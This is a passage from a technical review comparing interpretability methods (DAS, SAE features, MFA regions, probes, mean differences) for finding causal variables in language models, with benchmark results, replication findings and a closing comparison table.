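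Scoring only the answer a model generates may hide some of a swap's success. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces with a method similar to DAS and tested one at layer 19 of Gemma-2. The swap scored 46.3 when the model generated its answer freely, and 71.3 when they compared only the probabilities of the sum with the carry and the sum without it. The swap often made the right sum more probable than the wrong one, but the model then wrote some other number. However, the second measure is more generous because it is closer to what the subspace was trained to change.

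### Region-based and non-linear swaps

Shafran and colleagues tested MFA on eight combinations of model and variable. It beat the benchmark's SAEs on all eight, by 4 to 15 points at the best layer. It also beat principal components on seven and masked neurons on five. On the continent variable, it scored slightly higher than DAS: 85.7 against 84.2 in Gemma-2 and 81.6 against 81.1 in Llama-3.1. These margins over DAS are too small to mean much, because Shafran and colleagues scored MFA on the validation data and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark.

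On answer position, MFA was 12 points behind DAS in Gemma-2 and 21 points behind in Llama-3.1. In an ablation where the mask could choose only among the cloud centres, the RAVEL scores in Gemma-2 hardly changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39, not far above the 33 of a random subspace. This suggests that the region is enough to identify a city's attributes, but that the position of an answer depends on variation within regions.

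A 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited new methods for the same benchmark. Only one team entered the part on variables, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The team submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a tanh function, and the other also adds a small neural network.

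In Llama-3.1, they raised the average for continent from 75 to 84 and 83, for country from 58 to 70, and for language from 63 to 72. On the colour questions they gained at most 4 points. On the carry, the tanh version scored 53, compared with 54 for DAS.

The organisers want more controls before they accept that these gains come from variables in the model. They cite the proof by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm with a network. Some of the gain could also come from better training. Arad and colleagues say the added neural network operates only during training, so the final swap may be closer to ordinary DAS than the name suggests, and Mueller and colleagues did not tune their baselines exhaustively.

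Muratore and Mathis found that their method exceeded the published DAS scores on many tasks, but that the two methods performed equally well once DAS had the same amount of data and training.

### Probes and mean differences in CausalGym

The earlier benchmark *CausalGym* compared single directions from probes, mean differences, principal components, clustering, linear discriminant analysis and DAS on 29 linguistic tasks. In its published results, DAS scored far higher than every other method, including swapping the whole state. The median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on the size of the Pythia model.

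Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code passes the token positions of the base and source in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. With the order corrected, mean differences and probes came close to the whole-state swap on those tasks, while principal components and clustering still did poorly on most of them. The published ranking therefore underrated the two label-based methods that need the least compute. DAS kept its lead over every other method at all five model sizes they re-ran.

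DAS's lead is weak evidence that it finds the variable more accurately. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz added up the effects of swaps across thousands of layers and positions, leaving out the name task. Mean-difference directions had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state swaps, gradient directions had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times, without any training. This matches the linear calculation, where a direction between the mean difference and the readout direction overshoots the full swap.

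When DAS was trained to match the effect of swapping the whole state at each site, rather than to make the source's answer as probable as possible, it no longer exceeded that effect by much.

CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score on the real task minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. The median ratio of DAS's selectivity to that of the whole-state swap was above 1 only in the two smallest of nine models. The selectivity results favor both probes and mean differences over principal components, but they don't show that DAS locates linguistic variables better than probes or mean differences do.

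### Training on the score

DAS is trained to produce the outputs that the benchmarks count as successes, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that build their features without supervision. Feature masks have the same advantage because they are also trained on the outcomes of swaps. The gap between DAS and masked neurons therefore measures the benefit of choosing directions freely, not the benefit of training on the score. Mueller and colleagues did not include probes or mean differences, which are not trained on swap outcomes.

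Several held-out tests partly offset the advantage. Fresh prompt pairs reveal a subspace that overfits its training examples. Each benchmark submission is also tested on a private test set, which has new names and objects for the name task. Pairs whose answer should stay the same reveal a subspace that copies too much.

Changing the answer labels is a stronger test of generalisation. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces for answer position on questions with capital letters as labels. Swapping these subspaces without retraining succeeded every time when both prompts used lowercase letters.

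Swaps succeeded in 92% to 96% of pairs when only the source had digits as labels, but in 45% to 49% when only the base did, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. DAS and the paper's own method gave similar results. The subspaces hold the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the model also seems to use something else when it has to answer with a digit.

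None of these tests detects an effect larger than the network's own. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained swaps in the residual stream had larger effects than whole-state swaps, and this excess also appeared on held-out pairs, at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At more than half of those sites, the trained swap was also significantly more accurate than the whole-state swap. Comparing the two swaps at the same site reveals the excess, but this works less well on RAVEL, where the whole-state swap fails for a different reason.

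A subspace trained on correct answers can also outscore one that represents the model more faithfully on a benchmark. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the correct answers to science questions and another on Gemma-2's own probabilities for the four options. On held-out pairs where the model got the source question wrong, the first subspace transferred the model's answer in 72% of cases and the second in 86%. Yet the first scored slightly higher on the benchmark, 71.5 against 70.0, because the benchmark leaves out questions the model gets wrong.

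### Choosing among SAE features

Without trained masks, researchers often choose SAE features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why the correlation need not predict the effect of an intervention. Let F be the function that turns a hidden state into the output, and let ζ be a vector at right angles to every difference between the observed states. Adding ζ·(h − h₁) to F, where h₁ is one of those states, changes no observed output, so every correlation, class mean and probe stays the same. But the effect of adding tζ to a hidden state changes by t|ζ|², which can be arbitrarily large because ζ can have any length.

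The model's gradient supplies the missing information. Guo and colleagues tested this with four model-SAE pairs on tasks such as recalling facts and simple arithmetic. For each feature, they compared the measured effect of steering or ablating it, the effect predicted from the gradient, and the effect implied by a linear probe on the feature's direction.

For features from a standard importance test, the gradient typically predicted a steering effect only 3% to 5% as large as the probe did, and small pushes confirmed the gradient's predictions. For ablations of single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. That comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because it read only the last token. It predicted no change for features active only at earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues counted each such prediction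 as wrong.

In Gemma-2-9B, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that ranked first in the importance test barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as long. Guo and colleagues selected this example afterwards to illustrate the point.

They also used training data to choose up to ten features per task and then ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, for every model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance test in three of the four models.

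A method that selects for large effects should do well when the measure is effect size, so a good score does not prove that the features represent the intended concept. The gradient is also only a local approximation, and for most features its predictions were off by more than half of the actual effect when the push was five times the feature's largest observed activation.

### Features that never fire

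A feature can point in exactly the right direction and still be useless for a swap. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network that compresses 32 known variables into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs on the hidden states and matched each variable to the feature with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign. The usual standard counts a variable as recovered if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90.

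In a well-trained SAE, all 22 variables met this standard, but two of the matched features never fired when their variable was present. Ablating these two therefore had no effect, even though their cosine similarities were above 0.999. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired.

The paper's abstract describes those 17 as features that had passed the 0.90 standard, which cannot be right, because only about a tenth of the variables met it in that SAE. In a later run with deterministic training, which is a better guide, 3 of 18 recovered variables had inert features in the poor SAE, and again 2 of 22 in the good one.

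The two failures in the good SAE occur because the toy network stores some pairs of variables in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learns only one feature for the line, and its activation cannot be negative. Suppose the activation equals the hidden state's first coordinate when that coordinate is positive, and is zero otherwise. If the coordinate is −1 in the base and −3 in the source, both activations are zero, and swapping the feature changes nothing. A subspace swap along the same direction would move the state by −2. Steering also works, because it doesn't depend on the encoder.

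In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found good matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven matched features never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common this problem is in language models. But a researcher can easily check for it before swapping or ablating a feature by running relevant prompts and seeing whether the feature is ever active.

### What each method asks for

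DAS requires an algorithm and prepared prompt pairs, but some of this preparation may be unnecessary. Muratore and Mathis need only the possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. They pair prompts at random and take the target from the model's probabilities.

At one layer of Gemma-2, the method reached 90.8% accuracy for answer position, compared with 91.4% for a subspace trained on the prepared pairs and correct answers. A larger pool of prompts made up for the lack of prepared pairs. The method saves less work for the carry, because listing the two possible sums already requires solving the problem. On RAVEL, it did worse than DAS.

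The table compares the requirements and main weaknesses of the methods. "Swap targets" are the outputs that the hypothesis predicts for each pair of prompts.

| Method | Labels | Counterfactual pairs | Computation | Prior hypothesis | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | A value or class for each input | None | One forward pass per input and a linear fit | The variable | Accurate directions that barely affect the output |
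| Mean difference | A class for each input | None, but matched pairs help | One forward pass per input | The variable | Mixes in anything else that differs between the classes |
| Principal components | None | None | One forward pass per input and a matrix decomposition | None until the researcher interprets a component | Large variance with little effect on the output |
| Output gradient | None | None | A forward and a backward pass per prompt | Which output or later component to follow | Directions that hardly vary, and errors for large edits |
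| DAS | Swap targets | Yes | Repeated forward and backward passes for every site | The variable and how it affects the output | Effects larger than the network's own |
| DAS with a non-linear map | Swap targets | Yes | More than DAS | As for DAS | The map may compute the variable itself |
| Masked neurons | Swap targets | Yes | Like DAS, with fewer trained numbers | As for DAS | Misses variables stored along slanted directions |
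| Masked SAE features | None for the SAE, swap targets for the mask | For the mask | Large initial training, then a mask for every site | For the mask | Features that do not fire, and reconstruction error |
| Masked MFA regions | None for the regions, swap targets for the mask | For the mask | Large initial training, then a mask for every site | For the mask | Much weaker than DAS on answer position |
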